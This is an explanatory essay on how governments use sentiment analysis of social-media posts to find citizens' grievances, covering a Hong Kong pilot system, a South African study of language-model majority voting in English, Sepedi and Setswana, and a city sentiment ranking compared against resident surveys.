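# Using social media sentiment to find public grievances that government should act on, and how far it can be trusted

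## What it means to monitor posts for grievances, and how a system works

In government, social media monitoring means collecting public posts from social networks, forums and review sites and using software to sort them for officials. Much of that software uses sentiment analysis, which labels a text as negative, neutral or positive. Companies used the technique first, to track customers' opinions of their products. Governments hoped that negative posts would lead them to grievances, which are problems that citizens blame on a public body or expect it to fix.

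In an invented example, a resident of Sham Shui Po, a district of Hong Kong, writes on a public forum, "No water on Nam Cheong Street since 5am, third time this month. Is anyone at the Water Supplies Department awake?" The post is an actionable complaint because it names a problem and a place, and gives enough detail for a department to respond. A real resident would probably write in Cantonese, which has its own slang and characters and which most commercial tools handle poorly. *Natural language processing in government applications* (Ngai, Lui and Kei, 2025) describes a system built for such posts, which a Hong Kong government department piloted for about twelve months. The paper gives enough detail to trace the example through the system.

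### From a post to a decision

The Hong Kong system first collects material by searching news sites, blogs, forums and social networks for keywords that its users supply, so it finds the post only if an official chose the right words. A search for "supply suspension" would miss it, while a search for "water" would catch it along with advertisements for bottled water. According to *A Guide to Using Social Media as a Geospatial Lens* (Li, 2026), narrow queries miss slang and indirect wording, broad ones let in noise, and researchers usually have to revise the query several times. Collection also depends on the platform leaving its data open, which no agency can count on.

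By eight o'clock, forty neighbours have shared the post and a few automated accounts have copied it. The repair team still has one burst main to fix, and the shares give at most a hint of how many households have no water. But counting every copy would inflate an estimate of how angry the district is, and Li warns that reposts can distort estimates of how common an opinion is. Ngai and colleagues describe a filter that removes advertisements and other junk, and a classifier that learns an "irrelevant" category from posts that users have labelled. None of the modules they list removes duplicates or automated accounts, which a repair team could tolerate but anyone counting opinions could not.

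The software must then work out what the post is about and where the problem is. The Hong Kong system splits the text into words, groups similar posts so that a sudden cluster shows up as a "hot topic", and tags the names of organisations, people and places. Ngai and colleagues compared 39,433 of these tags with manually verified results and found that 93.0% of the organisation tags, 81.2% of the place tags and 71.0% of the person tags were correct. The Water Supplies Department would therefore probably receive the post, but a repair crew also needs the street, and nearly one place tag in five was wrong. Location is a general weakness of such systems. Few posts carry coordinates, as Li points out, and a profile shows where a user lives, which may not be where the pipe burst.

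The software then judges the post's tone. Three classifiers each label it positive, neutral or negative, and a weighted vote decides the final label. The software combines the labels from many posts into a summary measure. One common measure is the net sentiment score, which is the number of positive posts minus the number of negative posts, divided by the number of all posts. On a day with 200 posts about water, of which 30 are positive, 110 negative and 60 neutral, the score is (30 − 110) / 200, or −0.40. A department could set an alert for any day when the score drops below a chosen level.

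Nam Cheong Street can't be identified from that number. The number also depends heavily on whether we count posts or people. If one resident writes 50 negative posts and 50 other people write one positive post each, the score per post is 0. Scoring each person once gives (50 − 1) / 51, or about +0.96.

In the last step, an official reads the results on a dashboard. The Hong Kong version has a map of posts by district, a cloud of frequent keywords and links to the original posts. The official may check the outage with the engineers, open a repair ticket, answer the resident or do nothing. Ngai and colleagues had 30 potential users and senior officers try the system. On a five-point scale, the testers gave it 4.38 for gathering public opinion and 3.86 for improving decisions, the lowest mark in the questionnaire. One user wanted the developers to remove the sentiment filter and statistics from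 the local summary page. These results are testers' opinions of the tool, and Ngai and colleagues do not report how many complaints reached a department sooner or how many faults were fixed as a result.

The Hong Kong government also launched a Social Media Text Analytics System in September 2020, which may or may not be the one in the paper. According to the government's *LCQ21*, a written reply to a legislator that December, 260 staff from 29 bureaux and departments had registered. Together they logged in about 300 times and spent 33 hours looking at results each month. That averages under seven minutes a visit, enough to glance at a trend but hardly enough to read many posts.

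### Word lists, trained models and prompted models

The oldest classifiers are word lists. Someone gives each word in a dictionary a score, and the software averages the scores of the words it finds. *Stay Tuned* (Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, 2025) gives an example in which "good" scores 0.7 and "very" multiplies the next word's score by 1.15, so "very good" scores 0.805. Word lists are cheap and anyone can inspect them, but they take almost no account of context. The post from Nam Cheong Street has hardly any emotional words, so a word list might well score it near neutral. The Hong Kong developers started with word lists. They merged several Cantonese dictionaries and hired students to label more words from real posts. Accuracy rose and then levelled off.

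Trained models learn from examples instead. People label a few thousand posts, and the software adjusts itself until its labels resemble theirs. Later versions start from a language model such as BERT, which has already processed large amounts of text and represents each word according to the words around it. The Hong Kong system combines the first two generations, using two trained classifiers and a word list. In *Multiple-Domain Sentiment Classification for Cantonese Using a Combined Approach*, Ngai, Lee and colleagues (2018) found that this combination did better than the usual baseline methods. A trained model's labels reflect the judgement of whoever labelled its examples, and they become less accurate as slang changes.

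The third generation uses large language models, the kind behind current chatbots. An official can write the task in plain words, such as "decide whether this post reports a fault, and return the problem, the street and the responsible department". One instruction can replace several of the modules described above and needs few or no labelled examples. According to Li, these models are costly when the posts run into millions, are sensitive to the wording of the instruction, and occasionally produce made-up facts. They also face a legal obstacle in Hong Kong, where a February 2026 government guide forbids departments to enter personal data into external or public AI platforms. A complaint may well contain a name and an address, so a department there would presumably have to run the model on its own machines or strip such details first.

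### Precision, recall and F1

Researchers grade all these classifiers by comparing their output with labels from human readers. Suppose human readers find 100 real complaints in 1,000 posts that mention water, and the software flags 120 posts.

| | Real complaint | Not a complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

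Precision is the share of flagged posts that are complaints, here 80 / 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of complaints that the software flagged, here 80 / 100, or 80%. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 73%. Accuracy, the share of all posts classified correctly, overstates how well the software finds complaints. The software classified 940 of the 1,000 posts correctly, but a program that flagged nothing would have classified 900 correctly and found no complaints.

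Precision also falls when complaints are rare. If the same software, with the same error rates, processes 100,000 posts of every kind that include only 100 complaints, it still finds 80 of them but raises about 4,400 false alarms, so precision drops below 2%. Precision measured on a test set with a higher share of complaints can therefore be a poor guide to how many of the posts flagged for officials are real complaints.

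Ngai and colleagues report that the Hong Kong sentiment classifier had a precision of 73.2%, a recall of 77.5% and an F1 score of 75.3% on 3,156 posts. Each figure covers all three sentiment labels together. Staff who handle complaints would want the recall for negative posts alone, but even that would only measure how well the software detects tone, which is a poor guide to whether a post contains a request.

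### Sentiment, stance and complaint

Two more invented posts show why. One resident writes, "Great service from the water department again, truly world class." Another writes, "Could someone kindly look at the leaking pipe outside 14 Nam Cheong Street? Many thanks!"

A word list would label the sarcastic post positive, though its stance (whether the writer is for or against a given target) is plainly against the department. The post voices a grievance, but nobody could act on it because it doesn't mention a specific fault or place. The polite post is friendly and takes no side for or against the department, but it is the one that the department should answer by sending a crew. Better software would catch the sarcasm, but even a flawless sentiment classifier would put the request about the pipe among the neutral or positive posts, where an official searching for anger would not look.

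Research on political posts shows that sentiment and stance can differ. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, built the first collection of tweets labelled for both, and found that a tweet's sentiment helps to predict its stance but is not enough on its own. *Stance Detection* (2023), a guide for political scientists, gives the example "So excited to see Trump out of the White House!", which is happy in tone but hostile to Trump. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) includes a tweet with no emotional tone that clearly opposes legal abortion, and a tweet with negative sentiment towards Hillary Clinton whose writer supports her. Both sides of a bitter dispute may write angrily, in which case a tone score cannot distinguish them.

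Newer language models can recover a writer's stance if they are asked for it. Griswold and colleagues tested word lists, trained models and language models on tweets about Joe Biden and Donald Trump, which two people had scored by hand for stance. In tweets that named both men, scores from VADER, a widely used word list, had essentially no correlation with the writer's stance on Biden (−0.1, with an uncertainty range that included zero). GPT-4 Omni, a 2024 language model, reached about 0.78 when the instruction named the target. When asked only for sentiment, the language models did relatively poorly, especially on tweets that named both candidates. Further training on hand-scored tweets gave the best results. Newer models can presumably identify complaints too if asked for them, although American election tweets are quite different from complaints about a dry tap in Sham Shui Po.

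### Finding complaints, measuring opinion, watching critics

From the start, proposals to governments mixed several purposes. *The New Eye of Government* (Arunachalam and Sarkar, 2013), written at the technology company IBM, opens with the Arab Spring as a warning to governments that ignore what citizens feel. It then lists questions an agency might want to answer: whether there is negative chatter it should respond to, how citizens feel about its new programmes, and who its "advocates and sceptics" are.

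Arunachalam and Sarkar's method has three steps. An analyst first sets the search terms, the topics and a list of "hotwords", which are aspects that recur across programmes, such as claims or helplines. Software then scores sentiment for each topic and hotword, and finally the analyst looks for causes. They tried this on a large US benefits agency, using posts from June to October 2012. A crawler fetched 41,405 documents, from which the software extracted 16,954 relevant snippets. Disability compensation and pensions were closely linked to the hotword "claims", which carried most of the negative sentiment, and they traced this to a processing backlog. Suicide prevention was closely linked to "helpline" and was viewed favourably. The backlog finding is believable and useful, but Arunachalam and Sarkar report no comparison with processing records or a survey of claimants. They nonetheless expected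 such analysis to give "conclusive" insight into the minds of citizens.

Twelve years later, the officials who tried the Hong Kong system still wanted one tool to do several jobs that call for very different evidence. One hoped it would sort complaints into categories and pass them to the right department. Another wanted to measure opinion on policies faster. A third looked forward to a system that would let officials detect and manage "potential social unrest".

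To find individual complaints, a department needs to know that the flagged posts describe a real problem, that they give its location, and that staff can do something about it. Staff can check by visiting the street, or by comparing the flags with repair logs and hotline calls to see which problems are missing from each. It matters little if the resident of Nam Cheong Street is younger or angrier than her neighbours, since the pipe is broken either way. Who posts becomes important when the department sends its crews to the districts with the most posts, because a district with few posts may have just as many leaks.

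Measuring what a population thinks is much harder. The people who don't post count as much as those who do, and collecting more posts does not correct selection bias, the error that arises because the two groups differ. A measure of this kind needs to be checked against independent evidence, such as a survey or later behaviour. Li describes one index that was checked this way. Researchers collected about 29 million English-language tweets about vaccines, labelled 15,000 of them by hand and trained a classifier that was right about 74% of the time. They scored each user before averaging by place, so that the busiest accounts could not dominate. They then compared the result with vaccination uptake and survey measures of hesitancy, and found meaningful associations at both state and county level. These associations support using the index to compare places, but not to estimate the percentage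 of people who would accept a vaccine.

Watching critics means using posts to learn who opposes an agency or a government. The system must detect a post's stance towards the agency and reliably link the account to a person. Evidence of accuracy would help to justify the other two uses, but it does little to justify this one, since a more accurate system only finds more critics. An agency would have to show a specific danger, a legal basis and a limit on what it keeps, and account for mistakes that affect named individuals. In the Hong Kong figures, the tags for people were the least reliable, with almost three in ten wrong.

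### Sensor, skewed sample or surveillance

Supporters of monitoring argue that it is fast because people are already posting about their problems. Surveys take weeks and hotlines depend on people calling, whereas people post about a dry tap within minutes. Li reports that after the 2019 Ridgecrest earthquakes in California, a damage map drawn from tweets stabilised within about 12 to 14 hours. It broadly resembled the US Geological Survey's map of shaking, although that map also uses reports from the public. Supporters also point to the low cost. The system that the Hong Kong government launched in 2020 cost about HK$267,000 to develop and an estimated HK$161,000 a year to run, less than many agencies would pay for a few surveys. Li claims only that posts provide early information to use alongside surveys and inspections.

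Sceptics answer that fast results are no help if they are wrong. *Over a Decade of Social Opinion Mining* (Cortis and Davis, 2020), a review of 485 studies from 2007 to 2018, notes that all such work describes only a selective part of society. On political subjects, that part is mostly young, politically active or strongly opinionated. The review also lists sarcasm, slang, mixed languages and the shortness of posts as reasons why software misjudges what it does collect. Officials can find complaints elsewhere too. Hong Kong's 1823 telephone and online service handled more than 7.5 million enquiries and complaints in a single year, according to the Hong Kong Government. People who contact a hotline are also self-selected, but they have chosen to address the government and usually want an answer. The sceptics' case is strong against basing policy on a sentiment score, but much weaker against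 reading individual posts that report a specific problem, such as which street has no water.

A third camp objects to the monitoring itself. They consider it surveillance for a state to gather its citizens' posts, whatever it intends to do with them, because it can quickly change its purpose and will still have the posts. Defenders usually answer that the posts are public. Critics reply that a searchable government file of people's remarks is different from a remark made to neighbours, and that people who know about the file will write less freely.

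The Hong Kong system illustrates the concern that tools for finding grievances could also be used for surveillance. Ngai and colleagues let users relabel posts and retrain the classifier because its general-purpose labels did not suit some groups of users, "such as law enforcement". A Human Rights Watch statement, reprinted by the Hong Kong Herald in 2026, accuses the authorities of punishing ever more minor acts and targeting ordinary people for peaceful expression. The statement describes the setting but does not show how anyone has used this particular software. Surveillance is less hypothetical elsewhere. *Anthropic揭中國伊朗等國用AI監控異見人士* (黃, 2026) relays a statement by the AI company Anthropic that it detected and stopped several state-backed surveillance operations between January and July 2026. The targets included Hong Kong democrats, Tibetans and Falun Gong practitioners.

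A system can be designed to meet part of the objection. A repair desk needs to know the fault, the street and the time, and could delete the name of the person who posted as soon as it opens a ticket. Ngai and colleagues recommend anonymisation, encryption and limits on access. It is harder to protect people this way when measuring opinion, because the main safeguards against distortion, removing automated accounts and counting each person once, require the agency to keep track of who wrote what. An agency that corrects its opinion score more carefully therefore keeps records that are more useful for watching critics.

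## Sorting South African posts by government department with language models

South Africa has twelve official languages, so a department that monitors only English posts will miss many of the people it serves. The Hong Kong developers merged dictionaries and hired students to label posts so that they could handle Cantonese, and somebody would have to repeat that work for every South African language. Prompting a language model could avoid this work, because an official can describe the task in English and supply posts in any language. Mabokela, Schlippe and Wölfel (2025) tested this approach on posts in English, Sepedi and Setswana in *Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis to Detect Social Challenges*. Sepedi (or Northern Sotho) and Setswana are related Bantu languages with roughly 4.7 million and 6.6 million native speakers, and developers have little labelled text in either for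 training a classifier.

The researchers wanted a system that would show departments where citizens most need them to act. They chose ten topics from the president's 2021 State of the Nation Address, each within the remit of a department: employment, sanitation, police service, education, health, small business, transport, home affairs, rural development and agriculture. Their corpus contains 16,787 posts on these topics from X, formerly Twitter. A fixed list of topics limits what such a system can find. This list doesn't include electricity or housing, so a complaint about a power cut would turn up only if it matched a search term for another topic.

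People sorted the posts by topic, and the models judged only their tone. Mabokela and colleagues note that a language model could do the sorting too, but they did not test this. Their results therefore don't show how often software would send a complaint to the wrong department.

### Five models and a vote

The team tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, LLaMa 2 from Meta, PaLM 2 from Google and Dolly 2, an open-source model. For each topic, they wrote an instruction in English that named the topic, defined the labels negative, neutral and positive, and included the posts as a table. The instructions contained no labelled examples, a set-up called zero-shot. Instructions in Sepedi or Setswana worked slightly worse with GPT-4, so the team used English. Each post's final label was the one that most of the five models had assigned.

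The error rates below are the share of posts on which a model's label differed from the human one.

| | Errors, all posts | Errors, English | Errors, Sepedi | Errors, Setswana | F1, all posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 12.5% | 12.8% | 12.3% | 10.0% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4 | 8.2% | 8.6% | 7.0% | 7.3% | 94.4% |
| LLaMa 2 | 11.5% | 11.9% | 9.7% | 12.2% | 92.0% |
| PaLM 2 | 9.2% | 9.5% | 8.0% | 8.8% | 93.6% |
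| Dolly 2 | 11.6% | 12.0% | 10.0% | 11.8% | 91.9% |
| Majority vote | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 97.5% |

More than half of the posts about employment, the police, education and health were negative, while posts about agriculture and rural development were rather positive. Mabokela and colleagues conclude that systems that reliably detect social challenges in these languages are now feasible. That conclusion depends heavily on the vote, whose error rate is about a sixteenth of GPT-4's.

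### How often five models can be wrong together

A vote helps when the voters make different mistakes. The five error rates average 10.6%. If each model's mistakes were independent of the others', the chance that three or more would be wrong about the same post would be

10 × 0.106³ × 0.894² + 5 × 0.106⁴ × 0.894 + 0.106⁵ ≈ 0.010,

or about 1%, twice the reported figure. The vote can do a little better than that because there are three labels. If three models err but split between the two wrong labels, the result is a tie of two votes against two, with one left over. Suppose that mistakes fall evenly on both wrong labels and a coin toss settles every tie. The vote would then be wrong on about 0.65% of posts. An error rate of 0.5% is therefore arithmetically possible, but it requires mistakes that are as good as independent, and some luck or skill in breaking ties. Mabokela and colleagues do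 not explain how they broke them.

Language models probably don't make independent errors, since they learn from much the same text and are likely to misread the same sarcasm. Even a few hard posts can make the vote much less accurate. If 5% of posts are hard, and each model mislabels 70% of those but only 7.5% of the rest, the average error is still 10.6%. But the vote then fails on most of the hard posts and, if the models that err tend to choose the same wrong label, it is wrong on about 4.5% of all posts.

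Research on other tasks suggests that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The more accurate the models, the more their errors coincided, even when the models came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly.

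*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) is a closer comparison for sorting tweets than law exams are, because it covers the labelling of texts. In that study, a vote across language models raised agreement with human coders by an average of 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That gain is useful but much smaller than a sixteenfold cut in errors.

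Mabokela and colleagues report how similar the models' labels were, with average correlations of 0.77 for English, 0.79 for Sepedi and 0.80 for Setswana. They attribute the larger gain from voting in English to its lower correlation. But these correlations cover all the labels, and models that are right nine times in ten will mostly agree whether or not they share their mistakes. A count of the posts that two, three or four models all got wrong would show how often they share mistakes.

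The reported F1 score of 97.5% is also hard to reconcile with an error rate of 0.5%, or 84 wrong posts. When every post gets exactly one label, an F1 score calculated over all posts together equals accuracy, so an F1 of 97.5% would mean an error rate of 2.5%, or about 420 wrong posts. Researchers often calculate F1 for each label separately and average the results, which gives a lower figure if the mistakes are concentrated in a rare label. But for 84 mistakes to lower the average to 97.5%, the rarest label would have to cover only about 4% of the posts. In an earlier corpus by two of the same researchers, the rarest label covered at least a fifth in each language.

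The single models have the opposite discrepancy, with all five F1 scores higher than the accuracy implied by their error rates. GPT-4's F1 score, for example, is 94.4%, while its implied accuracy is 91.8%. The error rates and F1 scores may be based on different posts or on an unusual average, but the paper doesn't include an explanation. An official who wants one error rate for the vote would do better to assume 2.5% than 0.5%, which would still be a large improvement on any single model.

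### Newer models and harder posts

Results on other African-language posts are much worse, even with models newer than these five, which had all come out by 2023. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) collected 3,565 Setswana tweets from 2021 and 2022 and had three native speakers label each one. GPT-5 matched the human majority on 57.6% of the test posts when given no examples and on 62.5% when given six. Gemini 3 Flash managed 57.4% either way. A program that labelled every post neutral would have scored about 43%. In the government corpus, GPT-4, a generation older than GPT-5, supposedly labelled 92.7% of Setswana posts correctly.

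The posts themselves probably explain much of the difference. The tweets that Abdulmumin and colleagues collected include political and social commentary, which in Setswana is often indirect or ironic. The three native speakers who labelled them found them hard too. Any two gave the same label only about 80% of the time, and most disagreements were over whether a post was negative or neutral. Agreement was almost perfect when all three labelled a tweet within the same minute, and far lower when their labels were more than a day apart.

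The human labels in the government corpus look surprisingly consistent. Mabokela and colleagues report that "all annotators disagree" on 0.6% of a subset of 1,000 posts. If this means that every annotator chose a different label, the figure leaves out posts where only one annotator disagreed with the rest, which is the more common kind of disagreement. If it means that annotators disagreed at all on only 0.6% of posts, the posts must have been unusually easy, and the error rates would not carry over to harder ones.

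Results in other African languages give officials little reason to assume that a prompted model will work. In *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each had an average F1 score of 62.6% over 14 languages. On Xitsonga, an official language of South Africa, they scored 46.5% and 55.9%. *SAINT* (Yimam, Belay and colleagues, 2026) compared prompted models with smaller ones trained on labelled posts. In Hausa, a West African language, the best prompted model reached an F1 score of about 67%, while a small model built for African languages reached 93% after training on little more than a thousand Hausa posts. In German, the prompted models scored higher than the smaller ones.

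The Setswana tweets break this pattern, since GPT-5 with a few examples beat every trained model on them. A department can't tell in advance which approach will suit a given language, so it would need native speakers to label a few hundred of its own posts first. Mabokela and Schlippe (2022) point out in *A Sentiment Corpus for South African Under-Resourced Languages in a Multilingual Context* that written Sepedi doesn't mark tone, so *noka* can mean "river" or "waist". They also found that readers sometimes needed to know the cultural background to label a post correctly.

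### What the score leaves out

Mabokela and colleagues calculate a net sentiment score for each topic, which they call the overall sentiment score, and treat it as a measure of how much the topic needs action. Suppose that every post in one week is labelled correctly. Sanitation attracts 40 posts, of which 4 are positive, 30 negative and 6 neutral. The police attract 4,000, of which 800 are positive, 2,400 negative and 800 neutral.

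Sanitation: (4 − 30) / 40 = −0.65

Police: (800 − 2,400) / 4,000 = −0.40

A minister who ranked topics by score would turn to sanitation first, although the police drew 80 times as many negative posts. Because the score is a ratio, it doesn't show how many posts it is based on or how reliable it is. If readers had labelled five of the 30 negative sanitation posts neutral, the sanitation score would have been −0.53.

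The score also gives every negative post the same weight. A complaint about a queue at a Home Affairs office counts as −1, and so does a post from someone whose mother died waiting for an ambulance. Positive posts cancel negative ones, so thirty posts praising a new clinic would offset thirty reporting that another clinic has run out of insulin.

A department can also appear to be doing better because more people have posted plain reports of faults. The labelling rules that Abdulmumin and colleagues used class a factual statement about a negative event as neutral, and those of Mabokela and Schlippe class factual reports as neutral. By such rules, "Sewage in Church Street since Monday" is a neutral post. If 60 residents added posts like that to the sanitation example, the score would rise from −0.65 to −26 / 100, or −0.26.

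The score also doesn't distinguish problems that a department can fix from those it can't. Employment had a particularly low score in English, at −0.55. Unemployment is a serious grievance, but an official can't resolve it as they could a blocked drain. Mabokela and colleagues suggest that the government could respond to negative sentiment with community projects "specifically in the area concerned", but their score is broken down only by topic and language. A department would have to look for locations in the posts themselves, which the study did not attempt.

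### Why Sepedi posts are more negative than Setswana posts

Scores differ by language, and this finding has the greatest consequences for departments. Averaged over the ten topics, the score was −0.29 for Sepedi, −0.18 for English and −0.01 for Setswana. Scores for some individual topics were much further apart. In Sepedi, the police scored −0.84, sanitation −0.77 and education −0.71, while in Setswana, agriculture scored +0.64.

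Mabokela and colleagues offer two explanations and leave the choice between them to future work. Sepedi speakers may get worse services than Setswana speakers, or the two groups may express themselves differently. If Sepedi speakers do get worse services, the government should send more money and staff to their communities. But if they only complain more bluntly, doing so would take resources away from Setswana speakers whose services are equally bad.

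Errors by the models can't explain the gap. Even if the vote mislabelled 2.5% of posts and every mistake turned a positive post into a negative one, a language's score would fall by only 0.05. Small samples are a bigger problem. The paper doesn't give the number of posts in each language, but the overall error rates in the table match the rates for each language only if about three quarters of the posts are in English and less than about a tenth are in Setswana. That would leave about a hundred Setswana posts per topic, so chance alone could move a topic's score by 0.15 either way, though the average over ten topics would vary less.

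Other collections of tweets show how much the score for a language can vary. The scores in the second and third rows below are calculated from each team's published label counts.

| Posts | English | Sepedi | Setswana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten government topics | −0.18 | −0.29 | −0.01 |
| Trending topics, only tweets with emoticons (Mabokela and Schlippe) | −0.20 | +0.17 | +0.23 |
| Setswana tweets, 2021–22 (Abdulmumin and colleagues) | – | – | −0.27 |

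Sepedi tweets on trending topics were positive on balance, so Sepedi speakers do not seem to write negatively about everything. This somewhat supports the explanation that services are worse, although people may be blunter only when writing about the government. All of these numbers need caution, because the Setswana score changes by half a point depending on how researchers collected the tweets, which is more than the gap between Sepedi and Setswana that needs explaining. The search terms could therefore be a third explanation. If the Sepedi terms for policing were closer to "crime" and the Setswana ones closer to "officer", the Sepedi posts would be more negative even if nobody expressed an opinion of the police.

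Some evidence suggests that the language groups also write differently. In *Language-Independent Sentiment Labelling with Distant Supervision*, Mabokela, Schlippe and colleagues (2025) searched 7,000 tweets per language for 34 emojis that signal a sentiment, and found them in 84% of the Sepedi tweets, 60% of the English ones and 46% of the Setswana ones. More than a third of the tweets that Mabokela and Schlippe labelled mix English with Sepedi or Setswana. The Sepedi–English tweets scored −0.04, compared with +0.17 for tweets in Sepedi alone. Perhaps people turn to English when they are annoyed or want officials to notice. If so, a score for "Sepedi posts" depends partly on which complaints people choose to write in Sepedi.

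To separate the effects of service quality and writing style on sentiment scores, a study would have to hold one of them constant. Researchers could show people the same photographs and descriptions of faults, such as a flooded street or a closed clinic, and ask them to write a post about each. Half of the participants would speak Sepedi and half Setswana, and those who also speak English would write in either English or their African language, chosen at random. Readers fluent in both African languages would then label all the posts by one set of rules, so that a stricter team of Sepedi readers could not cause a difference in scores. Since everyone would be describing the same faults, any remaining difference would come from how people write.

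The next step would be to compare real posts with records of public services. Researchers could take water cuts of similar length in Sepedi-speaking and Setswana-speaking areas and check whether the posts about them differ as much as those in the experiment. They would also need a random survey, because only about 9.3 million of South Africa's 60 million people used Twitter in 2020, according to figures that Mabokela and Schlippe cite, and the kinds of people who used it may differ between the two language groups. The survey should ask how many days the taps were dry or how long the police took to arrive, not how satisfied people were, because answers about satisfaction would reflect the same differences in expression that the study was meant to remove.

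If Sepedi speakers scored 0.20 lower than Setswana speakers when describing identical faults, worse services, different users and different search terms would explain only the remaining 0.08 of the 0.28 gap. If the experiment instead found no difference, and the survey found more dry taps and slower police in Sepedi-speaking areas, the case for sending help there would be strong.

Without such a study, a department can more safely compare Sepedi posts with earlier Sepedi posts than with Setswana ones. Any habit of blunt speech would affect both sets of Sepedi posts alike, so a sudden drop in the sentiment score is more likely to reflect an event, provided that the search terms and the people posting have stayed much the same. Someone would still have to read the posts to find out what the event was.

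## Ranking South African cities by online sentiment

Sentiment scores are as hard to compare between cities as between languages. DataEQ's *South Africa Cities Sentiment Report*, a press release of June 2025, ranked four of South Africa's eight metros, or big-city municipalities, by public sentiment. DataEQ is a company that analyses what people write online about businesses and public bodies. Tshwane, which includes Pretoria, came first and Johannesburg last. The newspaper The Citizen presented the ranking as what residents thought, and called Tshwane the country's "favourite metro". Cape Town came third, although it usually comes first when pollsters ask residents.

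### What went into the score

DataEQ's *The Pulse of the People* (2025) draws on 296,497 mentions of Cape Town, Johannesburg, Tshwane and eThekwini (the municipality of Durban) on X, online news and community forums from December 2024 to February 2025. DataEQ calls these "non-brand" mentions, which presumably means it left out the cities' own posts. It labelled 23,319 of them using AI with human checks, and gave net sentiment scores of −9% for Tshwane, −14% for eThekwini, −18% for Cape Town and −29% for Johannesburg.

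The mentions include news articles and tourists' remarks as well as comments from residents. Cape Town drew some of its praise because the magazine Time Out had named it the world's best city, and such praise is of little use to a department trying to assess services such as the city's drains.

In Tshwane, 15% of mentions were positive and 24% negative, compared with 4% and 34% in Johannesburg. Only about half of Tshwane's 20-point lead in net sentiment therefore comes from fewer complaints, and the rest comes from more praise. According to DataEQ, people praised the delivery of clean water to Hammanskraal, north of Pretoria, but also clean-up campaigns led by the mayor, Nasiphi Moya, and the enforcement of bylaws. The city's most engaging posts showed officials acting against non-compliant businesses and illegal activity, particularly targeting illegal foreigners. In the net score, a post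 applauding such a raid offsets a complaint about having no water.

The city scores also depend on how much neutral material DataEQ collected. It gives separate scores for five themes, pooled across the cities, and all are far lower than any city's overall score:

| Theme | Share of theme mentions | Net sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Service delivery | 37% | −68% |
| Safety | 20% | −61% |
| Loadshedding (planned power cuts) | 18% | −86% |
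| Public transport | 15% | −69% |
| Cleaning up public spaces | 7% | −49% |

The weighted average of these scores is about −69%, while the cities' overall scores lie between −9% and −29%. If all other mentions were neutral on balance, posts on the five themes made up only between an eighth and two fifths of the total. A city that features in a lot of routine news would therefore score closer to zero than one that doesn't, even if the same number of residents complained about the same faults. Loadshedding also distorts the ranking, because the national power company, Eskom, orders the power cuts and a mayor cannot end them.

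### What residents answer when someone asks them

Two surveys can be compared with the ranking, one from before DataEQ's three months and one from after. In 2021 the research firm Consulta interviewed 2,537 people across all eight metros, online and by phone, and scored their satisfaction from 0 to 100. The Mail & Guardian's *DA-run metro favoured in citizen satisfaction survey* (2021) reported that Cape Town led for the fifth year running. In a poll commissioned by the broadcaster eNCA (2026), the firm MarkData interviewed about 1,000 registered voters per metro between 12 August and 10 September 2026, all of whom intended to vote in the November local elections. MarkData asked them how well or badly their municipality had been run over the last five years.

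The last two rows of the table come from the *General Household Survey, Selected development indicators, Metros* (2026) by Stats SA, the national statistics office.

| | Cape Town | Tshwane | eThekwini | Johannesburg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net sentiment, 2024–25 (DataEQ) | −18% | −9% | −14% | −29% |
| Satisfaction out of 100, 2021 (Consulta) | 61.9 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 47.2 |
| "Very well run", 2026 (eNCA) | 26.5% | 11.9% | 8.7% | 7.9% |
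| "Not well run" or "extremely badly run", 2026 (eNCA) | 36.2% | 56.5% | 58.3% | 68.7% |
| Consumers with water cuts of 48 hours or more, 2025 (Stats SA) | 95,000 | 385,000 | 512,000 | 829,000 |
| Households reporting irregular or no waste removal, 2025 (Stats SA) | 11.0% | 15.5% | 29.5% | 17.5% |

The surveys and the online ranking both place Johannesburg last, but they differ on Cape Town, which voters put 20 points ahead of Tshwane. Each city's margin of error is about 3 points, so that gap is far too large to be due to chance. The difference between Tshwane and eThekwini is small enough to be due to chance in both surveys.

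DataEQ's ranking matches the 2026 poll on the order of four of the six pairs of cities. A random ranking of the four cities would match on at least four pairs 9 times out of 24, so the agreement about Johannesburg is weak evidence that the online ranking measures what residents think.

### What the dates and questions allow

It seems unlikely that Cape Town was really doing worse when DataEQ collected its mentions. The city would have had to lose a 12-point lead after 2021 and then gain a 20-point lead by the middle of 2026, among voters whom MarkData had asked about all five years. The surveys give good reason not to treat the online ranking as a substitute for the overall judgement that pollsters asked for. They do not prove that DataEQ mislabelled anything, since it measured something different, the tone of three months of online mentions.

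The polls also have weaknesses. MarkData's questions, at least in the order eNCA published them, included the statement that many big cities "have been badly run" just before asking people to rate their own. The possible answers were "very well", "only averagely well", "not well" and "extremely badly". eNCA combined the first two to report that 60.5% of Cape Town's voters believe their city is well run, which is a generous reading of "only averagely well". These choices affect the percentages much more than the order of the cities, and Cape Town leads however one groups the answers.

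Party loyalty may account for part of that lead. The Democratic Alliance governs Cape Town, and 52.6% of the voters polled there planned to vote for it. In a national survey by the research network Afrobarometer, reprinted in allAfrica's *Ahead of Municipal Elections, South Africans Vent Frustration With Local Government* (2026), 58% of the party's supporters approved of their local councillor's performance, compared with 27% of all South Africans. Surveys can also miss poor residents. An earlier Consulta index left out residents of informal settlements, according to the news site IOL. Stats SA counts 16.2% of Cape Town's households in informal dwellings, caravans or tents. Afrobarometer found that 67% of poor respondents thought ordinary people were never listened to, compared with 36% of those who experienced no poverty, so a survey that misses poor households will probably make a city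 look better than it is.

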